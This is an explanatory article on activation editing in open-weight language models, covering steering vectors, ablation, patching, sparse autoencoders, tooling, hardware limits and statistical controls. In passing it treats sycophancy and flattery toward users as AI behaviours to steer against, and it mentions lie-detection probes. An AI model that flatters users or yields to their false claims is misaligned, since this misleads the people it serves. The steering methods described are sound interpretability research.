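# Editing activations in open-weight language models: what it can show about model behaviour, and how far the findings reach

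## What is an activation edit, and why does it need open weights?

An activation edit is a deliberate change to the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. A researcher alters an intermediate result, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the output with what the model writes without the edit. If adding a certain vector (a list of numbers) makes a model's answers more flattering, that vector has something to do with flattery in that model, though it is harder to tell how much.

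The more familiar ways to change a model's behaviour are prompting, which changes the input, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training. An activation edit leaves both unchanged and lasts only as long as the researcher keeps applying it. It requires access to the model's intermediate computations. For people outside the company that built the model, this nearly always means using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run.

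### From a token to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. In the text "The capital of France is", the vector for "is" contains no information about France at this stage.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). The attention block moves information between positions using components called heads. Each head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix information from those positions. A head can carry information about France to the position of "is", for example. The feed-forward block works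 on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic in full; in simplified notation, with h(l) for the vector at one position after layer l, it comes to

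h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

and so, after all L layers,

h(L) = h(0) + the sum of attention(l) + MLP(l) for l = 1 to L.

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Each token's vector therefore receives 64 additions, two per layer.

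At the end the model multiplies h(L) by a matrix with one column u(w) for every token w in its vocabulary. The result is a score for each possible next token, its logit:

score(w) = h(L) · u(w)

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Only the vector at the last position determines the next token. Because attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, the last position is also the only one with access to the whole text. This makes it a natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

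The additive structure explains why an edit in the middle of the stack can affect the final output. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the stream after layer 15. Later blocks don't overwrite it, so v remains a term in h(L), where it shifts the score of each token w by roughly v · u(w). Every block after layer 15 also computes its own output from the altered stream, and these changes can affect what the model writes several sentences later. However, Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information from the stream by adding its negative, so later layers may partly cancel an edit. Models also rescale the stream before each block uses it, a step the formulas above omit, so the effect of v depends on its size relative to the rest of the sum.

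### Why a direction might stand for a concept

Each of these internal vectors is called an activation, or sometimes a representation. Its 4,096 numbers are unlabelled, and in the residual stream the individual numbers need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, which are particular combinations of all the numbers.

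The idea that such directions correspond to concepts is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration is older than the transformer. In word vectors from 2013, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though the same step separated male from female in both pairs. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also found that many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

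The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, is very probably wrong. Researchers have found language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. The circle makes it hard to change the day by adding a vector, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector means "one day later". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but says that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

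The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support: sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the latitude of places, among others. But as Lee and colleagues argue, it is so loose that hardly any result could count against it. Evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models. Even the older evidence from word analogies was fragile. GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, reportedly got 75% of analogies right on one test and under 30% on a larger one. In two more recent models, researchers found a direction for relations that come up often in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a feature is a direction has a definite meaning only once its author names the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data.

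Activation editing requires only a much more modest version of the hypothesis. A researcher who adds a vector for politeness, for example, needs politeness to be close enough to a direction in that model, at that layer, for the addition to work. The experiment itself can test that. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the methods, nevertheless treats the full hypothesis as their foundation.

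Even if every feature were a direction, we should expect edits to have side effects. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a model can store as directions may grow exponentially with its number of neurons. A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so if a model stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Pushing the stream along one of those directions also moves it a little along the others it overlaps with.

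### Reading an activation and changing one

Researchers can use a direction in two ways. With a probe, they compute a simple quantity such as w · h + b from an activation h to check whether a property seems to be present. This doesn't change how the model runs. With an edit, they change h and observe what the model does afterwards.

A model that learned to play the board game Othello only from lists of moves gives a clear example of reading activations. Probes on its residual stream recovered the state of the board, but their accuracy depended heavily on how the experimenters labelled the pieces. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached 62 to 75% accuracy, whereas probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers. The black and white results alone would have suggested that the model did not represent the board in linear form.

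In a well-known example of changing activations, researchers at the AI company Anthropic increased the activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model then wrote more about the bridge.

A probe can detect information in an activation that the later layers don't use, so being able to read a concept doesn't guarantee being able to change it. For concepts that come in opposed pairs, such as male and female, Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that the direction that measures a concept matches the direction that modifies it under a suitable choice of geometry, which they call the causal inner product. But Lee and colleagues note that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the scores. Steering for sentiment and for less toxic text works best in the middle layers, where the link between reading and changing has to be established by experiment in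 each case.

### Where the practice came from

Later work builds on methods from 2023 and 2024 that are no longer state of the art. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) summarises how they developed. In activation addition, Turner and colleagues (2023) took the difference between a model's activations on two opposing prompts and added it during generation. They tried this on models such as GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small by present standards. Zou and colleagues (2023) named the field representation engineering. They ran a model on contrasting material, extracted the main axes along which its activations varied, and treated these axes as directions for concepts. For contrastive activation addition, Rimsky and colleagues (2024) returned to differences between pairs but averaged them over many examples, which gave a more stable direction than a single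 pair.

Later researchers added ways to remove a direction and to change an activation without altering its length. An and colleagues also note that all activation edits require researchers to choose the layer and direction again for each architecture, and that disturbing the internal state can make a model less fluent or worse at reasoning.

### What each level of access permits

All of these experiments use the internal state of a running model. Outsiders can access only as much of that state as the developer's release allows.

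| What the researcher has | Examples | What it permits | Activation edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | ChatGPT in a browser | Prompting and scoring the answers; showing that some behaviour can occur | No |
| Text and a few log-probabilities | Some commercial programming interfaces | Also estimating how confident the model was in what it wrote | No |
| Downloadable weights | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | Also probabilities for any chosen text; probes; edits; unrestricted fine-tuning | Yes |
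| Weights, training data, code and checkpoints | Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM | Also tracing a behaviour to training data, or to a stage of training | Yes |

The step from a few log-probabilities to all of them is larger than it looks. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something. A good test of whether a model's text respects the physical world is whether it gives "leaves", which is odd but would work, a higher probability than "water". A list of the model's top few guesses may contain neither word. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model that still let users query the probability of a token of their own choosing, and of none that exposed internal states. (They also argue that closed models are a poor basis for most scientific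 claims about models, for reasons that go beyond editing.)

Access to a model's token scores, or logits, allows one kind of intervention. An and colleagues steer a model without accessing its internal layers, by raising the logits of tokens typical of a style, such as easy or polite writing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the text matched the requested reading level 85% of the time, compared with 37% for prompting, as judged by GPT-4o. That may be enough for someone who only wants simpler prose, but the method doesn't show how the model represents difficulty, because it changes the logits after the model has computed them.

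A "closed" model is one whose weights outsiders can't access. Anthropic could edit Claude 3 Sonnet's activations because it had the weights, but nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on that model.

### What researchers do with the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) counted how researchers used access to model weights. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, and kept the 258 that needed the weights. Of these, 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals, including activations, attention and individual neurons, and 16% modified a model in some other way. This last category includes "vector injection", which is presumably steering. Activation edits therefore fall across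 the last two categories, and the study gives no separate figure for them.

For comparison, the team looked at 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which prompted the model. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned GPT-3 family models through OpenAI's interface, which showed users the training loss, validation loss and token accuracy, but not the model's internal state.

The study's design produces part of this contrast. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open model, so their percentages do not describe research on open models as a whole. Researchers can also hardly examine the internals of closed models when providers don't reveal them. Still, the count shows that researchers use the extra access heavily. It is only weak evidence about recent practice, since the newest model family in the sample came out in April 2024.

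Besides permission to download a model, researchers need the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest open models, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at reduced numerical precision and eleven at its original precision. The processors alone cost some $200,000 to $300,000, before the cost of servers. Most of the models in the CSET sample have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and fit on one processor or a small cluster. Hardware budgets push this research towards smaller models as much as any scientific reason does.

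Shared facilities relieve some of that pressure. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart run widely used open-weight models on their own machines and give researchers free access to the internal states. Researchers who use these facilities never hold the weights themselves. A company could in principle offer the same service for a closed model. Miller and colleagues attribute companies' reluctance to do so to concerns about intellectual property, competition and revenue.

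## How is an edit made and run?

Most edits start with a direction, which is a vector that represents some property inside the model. To make a model write in a certain style, a researcher finds a vector for that style, decides how far to move the activations along it, applies the change while the model writes, and checks whether the text changed as intended. The arithmetic only involves adding and multiplying vectors. Choosing which texts to derive the vector from and where in the model to apply it is harder, and the same formula can work well or hardly at all depending on those choices.

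### Finding a direction

An edit usually starts with two sets of texts that differ in one respect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) used emoji-heavy writing as one of its targets. A positive text might instruct the model to answer every question in an emoji-heavy style, then ask about calming evening habits. The matching negative text would ask the same question without the instruction. If the sets also differ in length, topic or language, the direction computed from them will include those differences too.

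The researcher runs the model on every text and records the residual stream at one layer and one position, often the last token. Each recording is 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, or about 8 kilobytes, so a thousand texts take about 8 megabytes. Recording all 32 layers at every position of a thousand 200-token texts would take about 52 gigabytes.

Next comes the difference of means:

d = (average h over the positive texts) − (average h over the negative texts)

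Averaging smooths out what varies from text to text, and subtracting removes what the two sets share, such as being in English or being a question. The researcher then divides d by its own length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

v = d / ‖d‖

Dividing the vector by its length gives a unit direction, a vector of length 1. Some researchers skip this step, so a "strength of 5" can be a much larger change to the activations in one paper than in another.

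Difference of means is the simplest good method, but not always the best. Ye and colleagues compared five methods, including averaging the positive activations alone and approaches based on principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. They got their strongest results by applying that analysis to the differences between positive and negative activations.

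### Adding, removing and replacing

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

Ablation removes whatever the activation already contains along a unit direction r:

h' = h − (h · r)r

The dot product h · r measures how far h extends along r, and ablation reduces it to zero. The amount ablation subtracts depends on the activation, and is zero if the activation has no component along r, whereas steering with a negative α subtracts the same amount from every activation.

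However, zero is not always a neutral value. Suppose the positive texts average 12 along r and the negative texts average 10. The direction is the same as if the averages had been 2 and 0, but ablation sets the component to 0, a value that neither kind of text produces. One remedy is to set the component to its average over ordinary text instead. Later blocks can also write the component back into the stream, so removing it at one layer may not keep it out.

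Activation patching needs no direction. The researcher runs the model on two texts, A and B, records an activation from the run on B, and puts it in the matching place in the run on A. For layer l and position t:

h'(A, l, t) = h(B, l, t)

If prompt A is "The capital of France is" and prompt B is "The capital of Italy is", one could copy the vector at the last position from run B into run A and see whether the model answers "Rome". A common measure of the effect is the change in the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". Patching replaces the whole vector, including any information unrelated to the question being studied.

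The researcher can make any of these edits at the prompt's tokens, at the generated tokens, or both. Ye and colleagues steered only during generation.

### A worked example

For example, suppose a model's activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and its average activation was (2, 1, 0) on friendly texts and (0, 1, 0) on neutral ones. The difference is (2, 0, 0), which has length 2, so the unit direction is (1, 0, 0).

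Now suppose the model must choose between a friendly and a neutral next word. It computes the log-odds, the logarithm of the friendly word's probability divided by the neutral word's, as the dot product of h with a readout vector (1, −1, 0.5). In a real model, this vector would be the friendly word's column in the output matrix minus the neutral word's. For h = (0.5, 3, 4), the log-odds are 0.5 − 3 + 2 = −0.5, which gives the friendly word a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 0.38.

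| Edit | Activation afterwards | Log-odds | Probability of the friendly word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 3, 4) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Steering with α = 2 | (2.5, 3, 4) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Ablation | (0, 3, 4) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Patching in (2, 1, 0) from a friendly text | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 |

Steering moves the log-odds by 2, which is α times the dot product of the direction and the readout. Ablation moves them by only 0.5, because it removes h's component along the direction, which is only 0.5. A weak ablation effect can mean that the text contained little of the concept.

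Patching changes all three numbers. The first change raises the log-odds by 1.5, the second raises them by 2 and the third lowers them by 2. The last two changes are unrelated to friendliness, and they cancel only because of the numbers chosen here.

The length of h is about 5.02, so the push of length 2 is large, at about 40% of that length. Some methods shrink the result back to the length of h after steering. Here that means multiplying (2.5, 3, 4) by 0.90, which lowers the log-odds to 1.35 and the probability to 0.79.

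The example leaves out later layers, which may amplify the change or cancel part of it. It also leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block. If α is very large, the rescaled vector points almost exactly along v and retains little information about the question the model was supposed to answer.

### Scoring the output

A strong edit can make the text unreadable, so a score has to cover more than the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues asked each steered model generic questions unrelated to the target. A second model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged whether each answer showed the target behaviour and whether it was still normal and readable. An answer counted as a success only if it passed both tests. Without the readability test, a model that wrote "cat cat cat" would get full marks for mentioning cats. They also compared a sample of the judge's labels with independent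 ones and had Gemma-3-27B score everything again, which did not change the main pattern.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, instead used small classifiers that return the probability that a text is toxic or expresses a certain emotion. They measured the damage separately, by the share of repeated phrases and by perplexity, which is higher when another model (here GPT-2) assigns the text a lower probability. Classifiers give a finer scale than a yes or no, but they introduce their own errors. For example, toxicity classifiers have known biases on texts that mention identity groups.

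### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

Difference of means yields one direction for one contrast that the researcher thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a long list of directions in advance. It is a separate network that someone has trained on many activations from one layer of one model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values f, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h approximately from those that remain:

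h ≈ f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + … + f(n)d(n)

Each d(i) is a fixed vector, the direction of feature i. The SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) have about 64,000 features for a stream of 4,096 numbers, and use at most 50 or 100 features at a time.

Steering then works as before, with d(i) in place of v. To find the right feature, researchers can run the encoder on a positive and a neutral set of texts and pick the features whose average values differ most. Eshraghi and colleagues added up the directions of several such features and scaled the sum to length 1. Researchers can also have a language model write a short description of each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, then search the descriptions.

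*Qwen-Scope* gives two examples. In the first, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty answer, found a Chinese-language feature near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. In the second, activating a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in literary prose. Both are single chosen cases, reported without success rates. The ranking alone is also weak evidence, because a Chinese-language feature would be active on Chinese text whether or not it had caused the switch. Suppressing the feature is a better test, but showing that the effect was specific would require a control direction of the same size.

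Training an SAE costs far more than computing a difference of means, so most researchers download one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of the Gemma 3 family. Producing it meant storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total, more than 30 times as many as the largest model it covers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a set for Qwen3 chat models and compares it with earlier releases:

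| Release | Models | Places in each layer | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Proprietary |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters | Residual stream | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |

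Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. This makes them harder to use for studying how an assistant behaves. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for both base and assistant versions.

Researchers who download SAEs still have to choose which dictionary to use. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the model card for one of these sets, lists SAEs with roughly 16,000 to a million features and recommends 64,000 or 256,000 for most purposes. A concept that is one feature in a small dictionary may be several in a large one, so the direction a researcher uses for a concept depends partly on the dictionary chosen. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team behind the release has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

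### Where the activations come from

To make a model write with emoji, it seems natural to collect answers full of emoji and average their activations. Ye and colleagues tested this against the alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They had 20 targets in four groups: mentioning ordinary things such as cats or coffee, adopting a style or mood, refusing, and giving nonsensical but readable answers. They kept the steering formula, the search over settings and the scoring the same, and changed only the text and the position from which they read the activations. These are the average success rates across the three models:

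| Text the model read | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question only | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

Averaging over answers, the natural choice, came last. The best source was the last token of a prompt that told the model to write an emoji-heavy answer, before it had written any of it. The team argues that steering works by recreating the model's state when it is about to do something, so activations from later in the text, which reflect what it has already done, are less useful. The ranking differed on Qwen, where the average over instruction, question and answer did slightly better than the last token of the prompt (53% against 51%).

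That second-best source works even though most of its tokens may come after the behaviour has begun. The team argues that a model halfway through an emoji-heavy reply is still preparing to write more emoji, so an average over the reply picks up some of the useful state. They tested this on 16 tasks where the preparation ends as soon as the answer appears, such as giving the opposite of a word. Activations from just before the model answered "small" to "big" steered it far better than activations from text that already included "small".

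They also applied the ablation formula to the steering vectors themselves. They took a vector built on instructions, questions and answers and removed its component along a direction built from the moment before the behaviour. Success fell from 52% to 31% on Gemma, from 53% to 33% on Qwen and from 23% to 15% on Llama. So a good part of the answer-based vectors' effect, but not all of it, came from something they shared with the state before the answer.

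Even the activation just before the answer reflects much besides the target. For example, one prompt leads a model towards mentioning dogs and breaks off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" also reflects the question and the unfinished answer. The team therefore ran the final question and unfinished answer without the instruction or the examples about dogs, and subtracted the resulting activation. On Gemma, edits using only the average of the positive texts succeeded 29% of the time. Subtracting ordinary negative texts raised that to 60%, and subtracting the more closely matched text raised it to 86%. On Llama, the figures were 17%, 35% and 55%.

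These are success rates at the best setting the team found for each source, so someone picking one setting in advance would probably do worse. When the team chose settings on one set of questions and tested on another, the last token of the prompt still beat the average over answers. Chen and colleagues, who looked at source texts for a few persona traits in 2025, came to a different conclusion, and the ranking may not hold for models much larger than 9 billion parameters. But the gap between 20% and 48% is big enough that, when steering does nothing, the concept may still have a usable direction and the researcher may have looked for it in the wrong tokens.

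### Layer, position and strength

The choice of layer matters because an edit works through the blocks after it. An edit near the last layer has few blocks left to act on it and mostly raises the scores of related words. Near the first layer, the model may not yet have computed the concept, and many later blocks can cancel the change. Eshraghi and colleagues followed common practice and steered at a single middle layer. The direction can come from a different layer than the one being edited, and Ye and colleagues searched over both.

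Researchers usually steer every token the model generates. Eshraghi and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by adding the vector at each token with a set probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. This is probably because the unsteered tokens still draw on the steered ones through attention, and on the words the model has already written.

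They also tried steering only a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start, this time using a single coin flip for the whole block. At the same coin bias, this worked less well than scattered steering, with about half the effect for fear. The comparison isn't quite even, since the block method never steers later tokens.

Steering fewer tokens did less damage. On Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose steadily with the share of tokens that received the vector. The best strength also went up as that share went down, so position and strength can't be chosen separately. A paper that reports a good value of α has found a value for its own model, layer and share of steered tokens. (Editing also isn't always the best way to get the behaviour. For sadness on Gemma, a carefully written prompt beat scattered steering at every share they tried.)

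The strength of a push is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activation it is added to. A push of length 2 is 40% of an activation of length 5 but 2% of one of length 100. Activations usually grow longer as each block adds its output, so the same α has a smaller relative effect in a late layer than in an early one. Length also varies from token to token. While training its SAEs, the *Qwen-Scope* team found extremely long activations, most often at the first token of a text in two of the smaller models, and filtered them out. A fixed α would barely move such an activation, and a few of them could dominate an average. Reporting strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer avoids some of this confusion.

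### Software for editing

Most open models run in PyTorch, a programming library that represents a model as a tree of modules. Each layer is a module that contains others for attention and the MLP. The basic tool for editing is a forward hook, a function that the researcher attaches to a module. Whenever the module finishes, PyTorch passes its output to the function, and the rest of the model uses whatever the function returns. For steering, the function adds αv to the output, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength.

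Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give an example in *NNsight and NDIF* that is small enough to run on one processor. They set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the". The model then completed the sentence with words such as "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes six lines of code with a hook.

Hooks have limits. As Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, explain, they reach only the inputs and outputs of modules, and they slow the model down. Attention scores are often out of reach altogether, because fast implementations don't make them available. Even reading can disturb the result. On a small Qwen3 model, most of the reading points they tested left the output identical to the last bit, but reading the vectors that attention heads compare changed it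 slightly in 16-bit arithmetic. Stopping to save a value forces the software to round a number that it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. (Different machines can cause small numerical differences as well.)

Fiotto-Kaufman's team built NNsight so that researchers could write an experiment separately from the code that runs the model. The software turns the experiment into an "intervention graph", a list of operations that marks where to read values from the model and where to write them back. The graph may not contain loops, so an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run. Researchers can save the graph as a file, share it and run it elsewhere.

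That last property makes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) possible. A researcher writes the experiment on a laptop and sends only the graph. NDIF runs it on a copy of the model that is already in memory and returns the values the researcher asked for. Several people can use the same copy at once because no experiment changes the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that running experiments remotely added a roughly constant delay and was worthwhile for models of 3 billion parameters or more. In the current version of nnsight, switching from a local run to a remote one requires one extra setting.

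Speed becomes a problem when an experiment needs thousands of long answers. Companies and many researchers use vLLM, an engine that speeds up generation by packing tokens from many requests into one batch and replaying a prerecorded sequence of operations on the processor. An ordinary hook doesn't work within such a recording. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by building the steering step into the recording. The user specifies the method, strength, layers and vector in a file, and can change them for individual requests.

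*vLLM-Lens*, a similar plug-in from a UK government code repository, tracks which tokens in a batch belong to which request, so it can steer one answer without changing the others. When its developers tested how fast it saved activations from a 30-billion-parameter model, it was eight times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, an older research tool. They ran the test on the cluster they had tuned vLLM-Lens for, and they expected an upcoming version of nnsight to be about as fast on one processor. vLLM-Lens is also less flexible, since it works only on the residual stream.

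### Memory, and why most studies use small models

Running a model takes at least enough memory to hold its weights. Open models usually store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB, one with 70 billion needs 140 GB, and one with a trillion needs 2 TB. A high-end research processor such as Nvidia's H100 typically has 80 GB, so the 8-billion model fits on one, the 70-billion model needs two, and the trillion-parameter model needs 25. The same calculation gives Solaiman and colleagues' figure of eleven H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. These figures exclude the memory needed for the text being processed and for recorded activations.

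Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs. According to the developers of vLLM, Inkling, a trillion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, comes in 16-bit and 4-bit versions. At half a byte per weight, the 4-bit version needs roughly 500 GB, or seven H100s. But rounding the weights also changes the activations, so strictly speaking, findings from the 4-bit version apply only to that version.

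The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that 84 of the 150 highest-performing language models had open weights, according to IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models*. Researchers have still tended to study weak open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked up the MMLU score of the largest open model in each of 184 interpretability papers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 61% used no model that scored above 40%, although much better open models were already available. That count is about two years old, and scores have surely risen since, but Ye and colleagues still worked with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 2026, and Eshraghi and colleagues with models of 2 and 8 billion.

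Memory explains part of this, and the search for good settings explains much of the rest. Adding a vector takes almost no computation, but finding out which vector to add, where and how strongly takes many runs. With 20 targets, six sources of activations and five ways of building a vector, Ye's team had about 600 combinations per model before choosing any layers or strengths. Five candidates each for the source layer, the edited layer and the strength would turn that into 75,000 settings, each with its own set of answers to generate and judge. Each answer takes about nine times as much computation on a 70-billion-parameter model as on an 8-billion-parameter one. Someone who wants to use ready-made SAEs also needs a model that has them, and the largest one covered by the four releases compared above has 35 billion parameters.

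Software is less of an obstacle than it was. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes, using four machines with four H100 GPUs each. Those sixteen GPUs hold about 1.3 TB, less than the 2 TB that the weights would need at two bytes each, so the run must have used a compressed version of the model. The run also only read activations with a fixed set of probes, and didn't have to search for an edit's direction, layer and strength.

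## When does an edit show what causes a behaviour?

Suppose a researcher adds a direction to a model's residual stream and the model starts flattering its users. The direction was then sufficient for flattery in that model, at that strength and on those prompts. If she instead ablates the direction while the model is flattering someone, and the flattery stops, the direction was necessary for the flattery in those runs. Neither result implies the other. For example, adding a direction can produce flattery even if the model never uses that direction when it flatters users without an edit.

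Neither result shows that the model can produce the behaviour only through this direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a model may represent the same feature in more than one place, and that normally inactive components may take over when an edit disables the usual ones. So even if the flattery continues after ablation, the model may have been using the direction before the edit. The direction may also be mislabelled, since a vector that a researcher calls "flattery" might instead represent agreeing with people, or the letter that marked the flattering option in a multiple-choice test.

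### A random push of equal size

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes. If disruption alone makes a behaviour more common, an edit can increase the behaviour even when its direction has no specific connection to it. Researchers usually control for this by repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length.

Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, because later layers are sensitive to some directions and nearly ignore others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched directions by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Their measure was the KL divergence. With p(w) for the probability of the next token w before the edit and q(w) for its probability afterwards, this is

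KL = the sum over all w of p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

It is zero if the edit changes nothing. The team adjusted the strength of each direction until the average was about 0.1 before looking at the behaviour.

The direction under test was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, so that it would stick to the facts when a user got them wrong. It was computed by contrastive activation addition, the averaged-pairs method described earlier, and raised the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 4.23 logits over 128 questions. As a control, 320 random directions were also tested. They raised the preference by 1.12 logits on average, or 26.5% of the full effect, and none reached 4.23. The direction clearly did more than disturb the model, but without the control a researcher would have credited it with the whole increase, even though random directions could produce part of it.

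Reversing the direction lowered the preference by 3.90, which is hard to explain by disturbance alone. A dose-response curve extends this check by varying the strength of the edit. The direction itself probably matters if the effect grows smoothly from small strengths and reverses when α is negative, but probably doesn't if the effect appears only at strengths where the text becomes incoherent. The curve doesn't show whether the direction is labelled correctly, because a direction for the letter B would also produce a smooth rise in answer B.

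### Controls that resemble the direction

Random directions are an easy standard to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Using a control exactly orthogonal to the direction being tested is therefore little different from using a random one. Beating either control shows only that the tested direction does better than directions that have almost nothing in common with it.

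Luo and colleagues tried two harder comparisons. They drew random directions from the eight axes along which the model's activations varied most, and again none of the 320 matched the original direction. They also made 320 sign-shuffled directions by taking the same pairs of texts, flipping a coin for each pair to decide whether to reverse its difference, and averaging as before. This keeps the texts and the method but should destroy the consistent contrast between the two sides. Four of the sign-shuffled directions beat the original, so it missed the significance threshold the team had set in advance (an adjusted p-value of 0.016 against a limit of 0.01).

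However, many of the shuffled directions weren't really alternatives. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8. To see why, suppose that every pair gave exactly the same difference d. Averaging copies of d and −d gives some multiple of d, and rescaling turns that back into d or −d. The control would then always be the original direction or its opposite, however many pairs the researcher used. More generally, with d(i) for the difference in pair i and u for the unit mean direction, the standard deviation of the cosines is roughly

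A = (root mean square of d(i) · u) / (root mean square of ‖d(i)‖)

A is 1 when all the differences lie along one line, and small when they have little in common. In this experiment A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and texts, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. So sign-shuffling separates the original from its controls least well when the pairs agree most closely, which is also when a difference of means should be most trustworthy. Failure to separate them is therefore weak evidence against a direction unless the researcher also reports the cosines.

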